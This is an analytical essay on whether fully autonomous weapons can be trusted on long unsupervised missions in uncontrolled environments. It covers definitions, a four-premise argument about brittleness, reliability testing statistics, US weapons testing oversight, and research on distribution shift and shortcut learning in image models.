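# Can fully autonomous weapons be trusted in uncontrolled environments over long periods?

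## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further human action once a person has switched it on. Navies have relied on simple ones for decades. The Phalanx and the Goalkeeper, automatic guns developed in the 1970s, defend ships at close range against incoming missiles. The crew activates the gun and sets the range of speeds and angles of approach that count as a threat. The gun then searches for, tracks and fires at anything within those limits by itself, even a friendly object. But the human-factors researcher Jan Maarten Schraagen writes in *Bounded Autonomy* that the gun is a last resort, that it fires at objects and never at people, and that the crew watches it throughout and can physically disable it.

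In a hypothetical case, an army leaves an armed drone in a populated region for a month, out of contact with any operator, to find and destroy enemy vehicles. During that month, the front moves, families flee in whatever trucks they can find, the enemy learns to hide its own trucks among them, and the trees lose their leaves. The ship's gun handles the same few-second problem repeatedly, but the drone's problem changes during its mission, when no operator can correct it.

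Some researchers and officials argue that machines can be very reliable at the gun's kind of task and still unfit for the drone's, because machines are poor at recognizing which conditions they are in, or that those conditions have changed. If they are right, trusting weapons to operate alone for weeks in an uncontrolled environment is a long way off. This matters to military planners because the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026 without an announcement, now states that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Bloomberg reviewed the new text, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

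### Autonomous and fully autonomous

Most of the debate uses the definition in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". Engaging a target means using force against it. The definition includes weapons that an operator can override, so the ship's gun qualifies. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model.

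Under the US Defense Department's policy, senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and designers must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a CSIS think-tank commentary written before the policy's 2023 revision, says that the policy did not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", contrary to what many people believe. The revised text contains no such ban or phrase either.

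The passage of time can make it unclear which of the two categories applies. The July 2026 Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt them one by one, it is hard to say whether they are still attacking the group that a person chose.

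The definition may change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the Directive and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the policy, which dates from 2012, had never had a fixed revision cycle. The update was still pending in late July, and the 90 days ran out on 3 September. The arguments so far are based on the 2023 wording.

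NATO's terminology database defines autonomy more strictly, as a system's ability to function without outside intervention, within programmed parameters and toward desired goals, on the basis of "acquired knowledge and an evolving situational awareness". Schraagen observes that at first sight this definition excludes the ship's gun, though a generous reader could include it by counting its programmed specifications as knowledge and its running model of the target as awareness. The American definition concerns what a weapon can do without a person, so a weapon can meet it while doing the job badly. NATO's also requires a grasp of the changing situation, which the sceptics think machines lack, so on a strict reading the drone they worry about would not be autonomous. The American definition is therefore better for stating the dispute, because it leaves open how much an autonomous weapon can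 grasp.

Neither definition covers the phrase "fully autonomous". *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, distinguishes three ways of operating a machine. In semi-autonomous operation, the machine stops after each task and waits for approval. In supervised operation, it continues unless the person watching it intervenes. In fully autonomous operation, nobody can observe it and intervene in time if it fails. Scharre's example is a household thermostat while the owner is out, because the owner learns whether it worked only after coming home. A fully autonomous weapon is therefore an autonomous weapon used with no person supervising it or able to intervene during the mission.

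The term "fully autonomous" describes how people use a weapon as much as what it contains. The Altius drone, from the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out an entire mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision to attack, according to Just Security. A change of orders could turn the same drone from a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. The term also doesn't imply intelligence, since even a thermostat can operate on its own.

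### Operating conditions, context and uncontrolled environments

A system's operating conditions are the places, weather, objects, behaviour, enemy methods and duration for which its makers designed and tested it. If engineers have tested a drone only on six-hour flights, a month-long mission lies outside its operating conditions, even over the same terrain.

Context means the features of a situation that determine what an observation means and which action is right. Suppose a camera picks up a truck with armed men in the back. They may be on their way to attack or to surrender, or they may be police escorting a convoy of refugees. The image could be the same in each case, so even a perfect detector of trucks and rifles wouldn't help. Telling the cases apart requires information from outside the image, such as what happened in the last village, what was on the radio that morning, and where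 the truck is heading and why.

An uncontrolled environment is a setting whose contents and changes the user neither fixes nor fully knows, such as a town in wartime. It can still be easy to operate in, as an empty desert is, even though refugees might walk into it unexpectedly. A test range full of smoke and decoys is difficult but controlled, because the people who run it know where everything is. In 2016, Scharre thought that militaries could probably already use autonomous weapons lawfully in some limited cases, against military vehicles or undersea, where there are no civilians, provided they restricted the weapons enough in time and space. Such restrictions make an environment more controlled.

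### The argument in four premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. A weapon's reliability holds only relative to its operating conditions.
2. Machines are poor at noticing that they have left their operating conditions.
3. In an uncontrolled environment, over a long period, a weapon is nearly certain to leave them.
4. Trusting a weapon without supervision requires that the weapon itself notice when it has left them, since no person is there to do so.

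Conclusion: trust in fully autonomous weapons on long missions in uncontrolled environments is not warranted, and will not be soon.

In this argument, a machine "notices" a change if the change triggers an internal signal that makes it stop, hold fire or call for help. The premises do not require the machine to be conscious.

The conclusion does not cover supervised weapons, short missions, or a stretch of sea containing only warships. It is a claim about safety, so a person could accept it and still favour autonomous weapons in general, or reject it and still oppose them because a machine should not decide who dies. The conclusion's last few words go further than the premises. All four premises describe the present, so they support "not now". "Not soon" also requires a forecast that premise 2 will remain true for a good while.

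The term "operating conditions" also has to keep the same meaning from premise 1 to premise 3, and its meaning can easily shift. If it covers only the exact situations that testers tried, every weapon leaves its operating conditions within minutes, because the light alone is never quite the same, and usually no harm follows. If it covers every situation in which the weapon would still work, leaving those conditions is a failure by definition, but a month in a town no longer obviously makes this nearly certain. A defender of the argument needs a meaning in between, where a weapon leaves its operating conditions when it meets changes that fall outside its design and testing and also impair its choice of targets.

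Critics dispute each premise. They answer premise 1 by arguing that training and testing on varied enough data can widen the operating conditions to cover nearly everything that happens in war. Against premise 2, they point out that software can already flag unfamiliar inputs and that tired soldiers miss changes too. The usual objection to premise 3 is that many changes don't affect the task. For example, a radar's emissions still identify it as a radar, whoever has moved in nearby. Critics also think premise 4 overlooks that people can do much of the noticing beforehand by limiting where, when and against what a weapon may act, which Schraagen calls bounded autonomy.

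### Two standards of trust

Premise 4 depends on what it means to trust a weapon. In *Trust or Bust*, a review of 45 articles on autonomous weapons, Cools and Maathuis (2024) describe a choice between regarding the weapon as a tool, which needs only to be reliable and predictable, and regarding it as a moral agent, which must meet a higher threshold. In their 2018 article *Trust but Verify*, Heather Roff and David Danks discuss a similar distinction between relying on a thing because its behaviour is predictable and relying on an agent because of what it understands and values.

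A climber trusts a rope in the first way. The rope has a rated load, and the climber keeps the load below it. Only the climber has any knowledge of the situation. A commander who sends a lieutenant to hold a bridge for a month trusts him in the second way. She cannot foresee what will happen there. If a ceasefire comes or the bridge fills with people fleeing the next town, and she has given him no instructions for it, she expects him to work out what she would have wanted.

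The standard for tools is enough for the ship's gun because the crew judges when to switch it on and when to stop it. The drone's user cannot make those judgements in advance for a whole month. Even a machine whose response to every input is perfectly predictable will have unpredictable effects if nobody can predict the inputs. The user therefore seems to need the standard for agents, and no accuracy score would show that a machine meets it.

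The choice is less stark than Cools and Maathuis suggest when they call trust a binary decision. People rely on a fuse even though it doesn't understand a house's wiring, because it fails in a known and safe way. A weapon that reliably stopped whenever it left its operating conditions would also be predictable in the way that matters, without having to share anyone's values. Premise 4 requires only this predictability, so the argument is more modest and easier to test than one that requires a machine with a soldier's understanding.

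American policy already contains a version of the requirement. Under the Directive, a weapon must complete its engagements within the timeframe, area and other constraints that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or obtain further input from an operator. A drone with no radio link cannot obtain that input, so it must break off. Some limits are simple to monitor, using a clock for the mission's duration and a navigation system for its area, but no comparable instrument detects when the trucks on the road have begun to carry civilians.

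### From Scharre's report to the present argument

Scharre's report already contains most parts of the argument. He left law and morality aside and assumed that the weapon does its basic job properly under most conditions. In his account, keeping control of the weapon requires the operator to be able to predict what it will do in the environment where it is used, including where it will fail, and to correct it when it does fail. With full autonomy, the operator cannot correct the weapon until the mission ends. The operator must then rely entirely on prediction, which is hardest in a setting that the operator does not control.

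Scharre measured the danger by "damage potential", the harm a failing system could do before a person corrected it. This grows with how hazardous the task and setting are and with how long correction takes. In the worst case, a weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and others of the same type, which share its flaw, do the same elsewhere. A person who must approve each attack is a natural fail-safe against this, and Scharre concluded that militaries should combine people and machines whenever possible.

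Scharre also gave the argument its word for the underlying weakness, "brittleness", meaning a sharp fall in performance just outside the operating conditions. He wrote that a machine does precisely what its programmers told it to do and cannot step outside its instructions and use common sense. He added that failures in complex systems, even if unlikely, are inevitable over a long enough time. This resembles premise 3, but premise 3 is about surroundings that change. Scharre was drawing on the idea of "normal accidents", in which the parts of a complicated system interact in ways that no one foresaw, and these can happen even where the surroundings stay much the same.

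A Just Security article published in 2017, as formal United Nations expert talks on these weapons opened, argued that machines master the task they were built for but not its context. When that context changes, they can go "from super-smart to super-dumb in an instant". The article conceded that researchers might overcome these limits fairly soon, or that the limits might last indefinitely. Scharre had similarly conceded in a footnote that a future artificial general intelligence, a machine with broad abilities like a person's, might take in the wider context, though it could bring more serious dangers of its own.

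Since then, people with different aims have taken up the argument. They broadly agree that today's machines are too unreliable, but differ widely on how long that will last. Schraagen uses the argument to calm fears of killer robots. He argues that drones that work in peacetime tests are not robust enough for war, and that the technology people dread may never materialise. Cools and Maathuis, who want such weapons to become trustworthy, list brittleness and the lack of human-like contextual understanding among the obstacles. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* reported in March 2026 that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, had called today's most advanced AI too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons while offering to help the Pentagon improve it.

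## Stating the operating conditions and measuring reliability within them

If a weapon's reliability figure applies only under particular operating conditions, an assessor has to write those conditions down before counting failures. A condition is specific enough if two people on the spot would agree on whether it is met. "Good weather" is too vague, but "visibility above two kilometres" is specific enough. The following list might suit the drone that hunts enemy vehicles, with its mission cut from a month to six hours so that it could be tested.

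| Condition | Written entry | Assumption left unwritten |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain | Farmland and villages, with maps under a month old | Shelling has not changed the landmarks |
| Weather | Daylight, no rain, visibility above two kilometres | There is no snow on the ground |
| Target class | Two named models of tank | Only the enemy drives them |
| Civilians | None within 200 metres of a target | Nobody is sheltering inside a wreck |
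| Enemy methods | Camouflage nets, jamming of satellite navigation | The enemy has no inflatable decoys |
| Duration | Six hours from launch | No ceasefire begins in that time |

Assumptions like those on the right go unnoticed because they hold on every day of testing. An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, generally locks onto the strongest radio source in its field of search. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, a 2024 article in the journal Ethik und Militär, points out that the missile usually cannot tell a military source from a civilian one. It could score perfectly on a range where every transmitter is a mock enemy radar. But its lawful use depends on there being no civilian transmitters nearby, an assumption the range would never test.

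Testers can also anticipate a condition but not test for it enough. Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) attributes the American Switchblade's poor performance in Ukraine to limited early testing, which left it unprepared for the jamming there. The Switchblade is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives on it.

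The assessor must also define failure. In 1999 an American aircraft dropped a satellite-guided bomb on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse, but the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates. A tester who counted every hit on the coordinates as a success would have counted this strike as one. For a weapon that picks its own targets, the most important failure is an attack on something other than a lawful target.

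### The rule of three

Suppose a weapon has a fixed but unknown chance p of failing in each engagement, independently of the others. Its chance of completing n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A weapon with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would complete 3,000 trials without failing only about 5 percent of the time, and a weapon with a higher failure rate would do so even less often. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000.

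Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), or about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after n independent trials without a failure, is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. The bound is the highest failure rate that fits the evidence reasonably well. The true rate may be far lower, but even a flawless weapon would have the same bound after the same number of trials.

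An army might require that an autonomous weapon make at most one wrongful attack in 10,000 engagements. Ukraine launches about 9,000 drones a day by Steckler's figures. If each flight were one engagement by an autonomous weapon, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean nearly one wrongful attack every day. To show that a weapon meets this limit, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if it fails once.

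The number of trials needed grows quickly when conditions vary. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather, five target types and four enemy methods make 400 combinations. If testers must show the bound separately for each, they need 400 × 30,000, or 12 million, failure-free trials. A test range that ran one trial every ten minutes, day and night, would finish 30,000 in about seven months and 12 million in about 228 years.

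Each combination needs its own proof because a weapon can have a low average failure rate and still fail often in one combination. If the 400 are equally common in use, 30,000 trials spread evenly across them would establish the same bound for the average engagement. But a weapon that never fails in 399 combinations and fails once in every 25 engagements in the last also averages 1 failure in 10,000. If that last combination is "village, fog, trucks, decoys", people in those conditions face a failure rate of 1 in 25.

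Engineers can often fill such gaps by reasoning from one condition to similar ones. A rifle that works in dry weather and in heavy rain will probably work in drizzle. This reasoning is less safe with machine-learned software. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) contrasts mechanical systems, which usually fail in predictable and repeatable ways, with AI, whose failures can depend on context and are hard to anticipate. An autonomous weapon therefore needs between 30,000 and 12 million trials, depending on how far its makers can justify applying results from one combination of conditions to another.

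### Earlier results on the limits of testing

Software engineers identified this limit before anyone applied it to autonomous weapons. Ricky Butler and George Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems such as an airliner's flight controls, where designers aim for around one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single machine. Butler and Finelli also rejected a popular solution, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the system uses the majority result. The reliability calculated for such a system is valid only if the versions fail independently, and confirming this at such low failure rates would also take too much testing.

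In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993) concluded that combining other evidence, such as a record of good engineering practice or a falling failure rate, helps but is not enough to show that a system meets the most demanding reliability targets. They also showed that someone who starts with no knowledge of a system and sees it run for some period without failing can give only about even odds that it will run that long again without failing.

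Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the same arithmetic for cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million, the number of miles that driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show, at 95 percent confidence, that they are no deadlier. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. (What the cars' crash records have since shown is a separate matter.)

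These results do not rule out testing a weapon to a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a far looser standard than an airliner's. A rich country could afford the 30,000 trials this requires for a cheap drone. Autonomous weapons are hard to test mainly because they can meet so many different situations.

### Safety integrity levels

The international standard IEC 61508 sorts industrial safety functions, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, into four safety integrity levels according to how rarely they may fail. Andrew Lohn, in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), proposed measuring AI against this scale. The levels for functions that operators seldom use are as follows, with the number of trials that the rule of three would require.

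| Safety integrity level | Must fail less often than | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 uses | 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 uses | 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 uses | 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 uses | 30,000 |

Lohn argued that even on inputs similar to their training data, the most celebrated AI systems of the time, such as image classifiers and speech recognizers, failed orders of magnitude more often than the critical systems that industry certifies. AI has improved greatly since then, but there is little public evidence about military systems. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that in the most recent public test result for Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting software, from 2024, it identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time. That falls short of even level 1. However, a misidentified object doesn't necessarily lead to a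 wrongful attack, because people are supposed to review Maven's output.

Lohn's remedy was to design systems that stay safe even though their AI component fails fairly often. If a drone's classifier picks a wrong target once in 100 engagements, and a separate check misses one in 100 of those errors, the drone attacks a wrong target once in 10,000 engagements. But Butler and Finelli's objection applies here too. If fog causes both the classifier and the check to fail, multiplying the two rates no longer gives the drone's error rate, and testers have to test the whole drone.

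On the Pentagon's more familiar scale, the nine technology readiness levels, a system reaches level 7 when a prototype works in an operational environment. Browne and Bailey warn that an AI component can reach this level and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. The rule of three is too rough for a single demonstration, but the exact formula gives a 95 percent upper confidence bound of 95 percent on the failure rate after one success in one trial.

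### Where the trials come from

All these calculations assume the trials are a random sample of the engagements the weapon will meet in use. A tester learns little more from 30,000 runs against the same truck in the same clearing than from a few. Suppose 2 percent of real engagements involve something absent from the tests, such as refugees in army trucks, and the weapon attacks wrongly in half of those. Its true failure rate is then at least 1 in 100, a hundred times the bound its perfect test record seemed to establish.

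A driverless taxi company comes close to meeting this requirement because its cars already drive in the streets where they will carry passengers. Steckler notes that the latest dataset from Waymo, one such company, covers more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where it expects to operate, and that no comparable dataset exists for autonomous systems bound for unfamiliar battlefields. An army cannot collect data from its next war in advance. Its enemy will also look for conditions the testers missed and create them more often, so a condition that was rare in testing can become common because the weapon handles it badly.

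The trials must also test the same version of the weapon. Strictly, any change to its software resets the count, even one that fixes a fault found in testing. Kane and Chaudhry observe that the large AI models the Pentagon is adopting change every few months, and they want independent testers to retest every version. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had already called for "an entirely new type" of testing in 2021 (quoted in the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems*, 2023). The commission wanted testing to continue through development, deployment and maintenance.

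Simulation is the obvious way to run 12 million trials. A computer can run thousands of engagements overnight, place civilians where no live test could put them, and repeat the whole set after each update. Browne and Bailey think simulators and digital twins (software copies of particular systems) make broad testing more practical than it used to be. Simulation is especially good at finding faults. If a simulated drone attacks an ambulance, engineers can investigate that specific failure and often check it with a few live trials.

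A clean record in simulation is weaker evidence, because the simulated world contains only what its programmers thought to include. If they never imagined people sheltering in wrecked tanks, no number of runs will show how the drone treats such people. If the simulator misrepresents one engagement in 1,000, the weapon could fail in every one of those, and further runs cannot bring the bound on its real-world failure rate below 1 in 1,000. By the rule of three, testers would have to compare the simulator with about 30,000 live engagements, with no mismatches, to show that it goes wrong in fewer than 1 in 10,000. Simulation can greatly reduce the live testing needed for each combination of conditions, but only to the extent that somebody has checked it against reality.

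### Whether a weapon needs a reliability figure at all

*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* replies to this approach by arguing that reliability is never a single score. A rifle that rarely jams in a temperate forest may jam often in a sandy desert, and a trained marine who clears the sand will get better results from it than a novice. Assessors should therefore ask whether a system is reliable for a given task in the hands of a given user. On this view, unreliability is a reason to restrict where and how an army uses an autonomous weapon, but it cannot justify rejecting all such weapons.

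This is a good reply to critics who call autonomous weapons unreliable without saying what they are unreliable at. But it is consistent with premise 1, and it means the assessor has to show reliability for different users as well as different conditions. The marine in the example also keeps the rifle working by noticing the sand and removing it. The user of a fully autonomous weapon applies skill in preparing the weapon and choosing the mission, but nobody is there to fix such problems after launch. The author accepts this for narrow missions, such as clearing a purely military trench within a short time window, where few problems would be left for a user to notice.

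Another objection is that armies have never held their weapons to standards like one failure in 10,000. The THAAD missile-defence system began tests in 1995, failed them for years and entered service only in 2008. Steckler says it failed again after software upgrades as late as 2020, yet American forces in the Middle East now depend on it. Even if a missile passed 50 flight tests in a row, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 6 percent. It may seem unfair to demand far more of a drone just because software picks its targets.

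The comparison works for failures of the same kind. An interceptor that misses leaves the people it was defending no worse off than they would have been without it, but an autonomous weapon that attacks the wrong target harms people who would otherwise have been safe. That is a reason to set a stricter limit on wrongful attacks than on misses and duds, though it doesn't show that the limit should be 1 in 10,000.

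A standard relative to people would be easier to defend. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Mary Cummings, a roboticist and former US Navy pilot, proposed that an autonomous weapon used against moving or unexpected targets should have to be proven significantly better than humans in similar circumstances. If soldiers attack wrongly once in 100 engagements, testers could show that the weapon does no worse by running 300 trials per combination without a wrongful attack, or 120,000 for all 400. But they would first need to know how often soldiers err in each combination. Cummings added that engineers did not know how to test such systems for errors in unforeseen conditions, a problem that changing the threshold would not solve.

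### Weapons testing in the United States

US law requires field tests of weapons under realistic combat conditions. The armed services have their own test teams, and since the 1980s the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has overseen major programmes independently and reported to Congress. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. It had employed 94 people, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth wrote that redundant functions were slowing the delivery of weapons, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. A letter from members of Congress who oppose the cut, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), puts the staff reduction higher, at about 74 percent, measured from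 126 authorized civilian posts.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Some processes had become simpler, but the remaining staff had more programmes than they could handle, some in unfamiliar fields, and had trouble accessing test data for about two months. They told GAO that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls, though GAO's summary names no weapon for which this has happened. GAO's tables show that civilian posts had recovered to 45 by January 2026, while the number of programmes the office oversaw had fallen from 265 to 173.

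Fast-track programmes get the least scrutiny. In February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, and its staff feared that the services might use the fast track to avoid testing requirements, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Two former heads of the office warned in War on the Rocks (2025) against finding out too late "that AI guidance fails under enemy jamming".

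The Pentagon has even less capacity to test AI. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), citing another GAO audit, reported that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. For that audit, GAO surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI weapon or tool. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six said that their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten officials are a small sample of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage. Still, without monitoring, nobody would learn whether the conditions of use matched those of the tests. Congress has authorized a testing sandbox and an evaluation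 team for military AI, but Kane and Chaudhry, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, an AI-safety group, wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for both.

By the end of July 2026, the test office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its public website. An official said this was because foreign adversaries could use AI to piece together American vulnerabilities from them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That may be a real danger, but without the reports the public cannot see how many trials a weapon passed or under what conditions.

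Meanwhile, the Pentagon wants to move faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a September 2026 memo on defences against drones tells approval officials to use test results that another part of the government has already accepted, when commanders face the same threat. This avoids repeated work if the conditions are the same, but officials can judge that only if the first testers wrote them down. For autonomous weapons in general, the leaders of a new Pentagon programme, Project Agincourt, wrote in an October letter that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems expand. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the letter gave no start date for operational testing.

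Combat tests weapons in the conditions where they are used, which test ranges do not. Ukraine has cut its approval time for drones from one or two years to as little as two weeks, and a soldier told Steckler that when a drone fails, "we simply stop using it." Steckler thinks this works for cheap drones with human pilots but would work less well for more autonomous systems, whose failures have worse consequences. He wants the Pentagon's testing "modernized, not eliminated". Learning from combat also requires someone to notice the failures. A pilot watching a video feed usually knows when a drone has attacked the wrong truck, but if a fully autonomous weapon makes the same mistake while out of contact, its users may never find out and may record the engagement as a success.

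## Testing how performance holds up when conditions change

An army that has tested a drone over farmland in summer may need to use it over a town in winter. According to Premise 1, the summer results no longer show how reliable the drone is. Critics answer that a system with varied enough training data will cope with the change. Both claims concern distribution shift, a difference between the data that engineers used to train and test a system and the data it receives in use. Researchers can check the claims by comparing a system's performance on familiar data with its performance on data that differ in a known way.

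The usual test of machine-learned software cannot show how it will perform when conditions change. Colijn and Podar (2025) explain in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* that developers commonly split one dataset at random, train the software on one part and test it on the other. If all the pictures in the dataset come from the same forest in the same July, the test pictures do too. To learn how the software performs in a different forest, testers have to keep all the pictures from one forest out of the training data and use them for the test.

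### Four kinds of shift

Suppose a drone's classifier gives an image x a label y, either "military" or "civilian". Conditions can change in four ways that matter here.

A vehicle can look different when snow covers it, its crew repaints it, or the fighting moves to another landscape. This changes the mix of images a weapon receives, but not the correct label for any given image. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that learned from forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in the desert. It also warns that varied training data may not be enough. If engineers train a weapon on many landscapes but keep adjusting it until it does well on a test range in temperate Europe, it may get worse in the tropics, where nobody checks it.

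The base rate, which is the share of objects in the area that are lawful military targets, may change. If an armoured brigade withdraws and farmers return, tanks and tractors each look as they did before, but far fewer of the vehicles are tanks.

The meaning of an object can change while its appearance stays the same. Colijn and Podar mention changes in uniforms and in legal definitions. If an army gives its old trucks to a rescue service, images that a classifier once correctly labelled "military" now need the opposite label. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an autonomous border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack. Whether a shot is a warning depends on the state of relations between two countries, which a microphone cannot detect.

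An enemy may also make changes on purpose, and these can take any of the forms above.

More training data helps with some of these shifts much more than others. Pictures of snow-covered tanks should help a classifier recognize tanks in snow, but it can't learn from more pictures what share of the trucks in a valley are military this week, or that a ceasefire began at noon. The critics' reply to premise 1 is therefore most promising for new appearances, which researchers have also studied most.

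### Shortcut learning

Models often fail when targets look unfamiliar because of shortcut learning, which means relying on cues that happened to accompany the target in the training data. *GridVQA-X* (2026) compares this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from the people watching him.

Suppose engineers train a tank detector on photographs of tanks on a muddy training ground and civilian trucks on paved roads. The software learns whatever reduces its errors on these pictures. Mud predicts "tank" perfectly and is easier to detect than the shape of a turret, so the software may learn to rely on mud. Testing it on a random sample of pictures held back from training would not reveal the problem, because the tanks in those pictures are also surrounded by mud. In combat, the detector could then miss tanks parked on roads and select a tractor in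 a muddy field as a target.

Real systems make comparable mistakes. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona gave photographs of cows to a commercial image-recognition service. The service labeled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with 99 percent confidence. For cows on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but not "cow".

### Animals in unfamiliar places

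Beery and colleagues then measured the effect of new surroundings with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. No photographer chooses the shot, and each camera's background stays much the same. They used 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, covering 15 kinds of animal. They trained a neural network on pictures that ten of the cameras took on even-numbered days, then tested it on odd-day pictures from the same ten cameras and on pictures from nine cameras not used in training. Alternating the days kept the seasons equal, and staying in one region kept the species largely the same.

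The network misidentified 19 percent of the animals at familiar sites and 41 percent at new ones. Cropping each picture to a box around the animal reduced the errors to 8 percent at familiar sites and 20 percent at new ones. The error rate still more than doubled at new sites with most of the scenery removed, so relying on the background was probably only part of the cause. Lighting and camera position also differ between sites.

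Training on more pictures of the same places barely helped. The network got 80.6 percent right at new sites when trained on a quarter of the available cropped images from each training site, and 83.4 percent when trained on all of them. But software that only had to find an animal in a short burst of frames, without identifying it, did almost as well at new sites as at familiar ones. Similarly, a weapon's software may be able to find a vehicle almost anywhere and still be unable to tell whose it is.

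*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) extended this kind of test to ten datasets from different fields. Five of its results appear below. Scoring methods differ by task, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | What changes | Score in familiar conditions | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming animals in camera-trap photographs | Camera | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Detecting tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
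| Finding ears of wheat in photographs | Place and time | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | Year and region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Completing lines of computer code | Codebase | 75.4 | 67.9 |

For some of the tasks, including wheat and land use, Koh and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of old and new conditions. Those models did better on the new conditions, so performance had dropped partly because the original models weren't trained on them, not just because the test was harder. They also tried three existing training methods meant to make models less sensitive to such changes. On most datasets, these methods did no better than ordinary training, and sometimes they did much worse.

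WILDS cannot show how common such drops are, because its datasets were chosen for having them. It also lists realistic shifts that caused no appreciable drop, such as a change of location when recognizing objects from a car. A weapon's performance will not necessarily drop every time its surroundings change, but its makers cannot tell which changes will matter without testing them.

### What larger models have changed

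The image networks in these experiments were small by today's standards. Many researchers now start from foundation models, which have already learned from huge and varied collections of images. One of the best known is OpenAI's CLIP, which learned to match images with written descriptions.

In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) tested several such models on the animals from the 2018 experiment. The best, a version of CLIP adapted to camera traps, got 91.7 percent right at familiar sites and 84.5 percent at new ones. Its error rates were therefore about 8 and 16 percent, while Beery and colleagues found rates of 8 and 20 percent on cropped pictures. The comparison is rough because the two teams filtered the images differently, but the gap between familiar and new sites seems to have shrunk by about a third.

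Accuracy fell much more over a longer move. After Santamaria and colleagues adapted CLIP to pictures from the Serengeti, in Africa, it got 85 percent right there but only 16 percent at the new American sites. Many of the species also differ, so unfamiliar scenery cannot explain the whole drop. However, CLIP got 35 percent of the same American pictures right before its African training, so specializing it for one continent cut its accuracy on the other by about half. An army that tunes a general model to one theatre of war could cause a similar loss elsewhere without noticing, because every test in that theatre would show an improvement.

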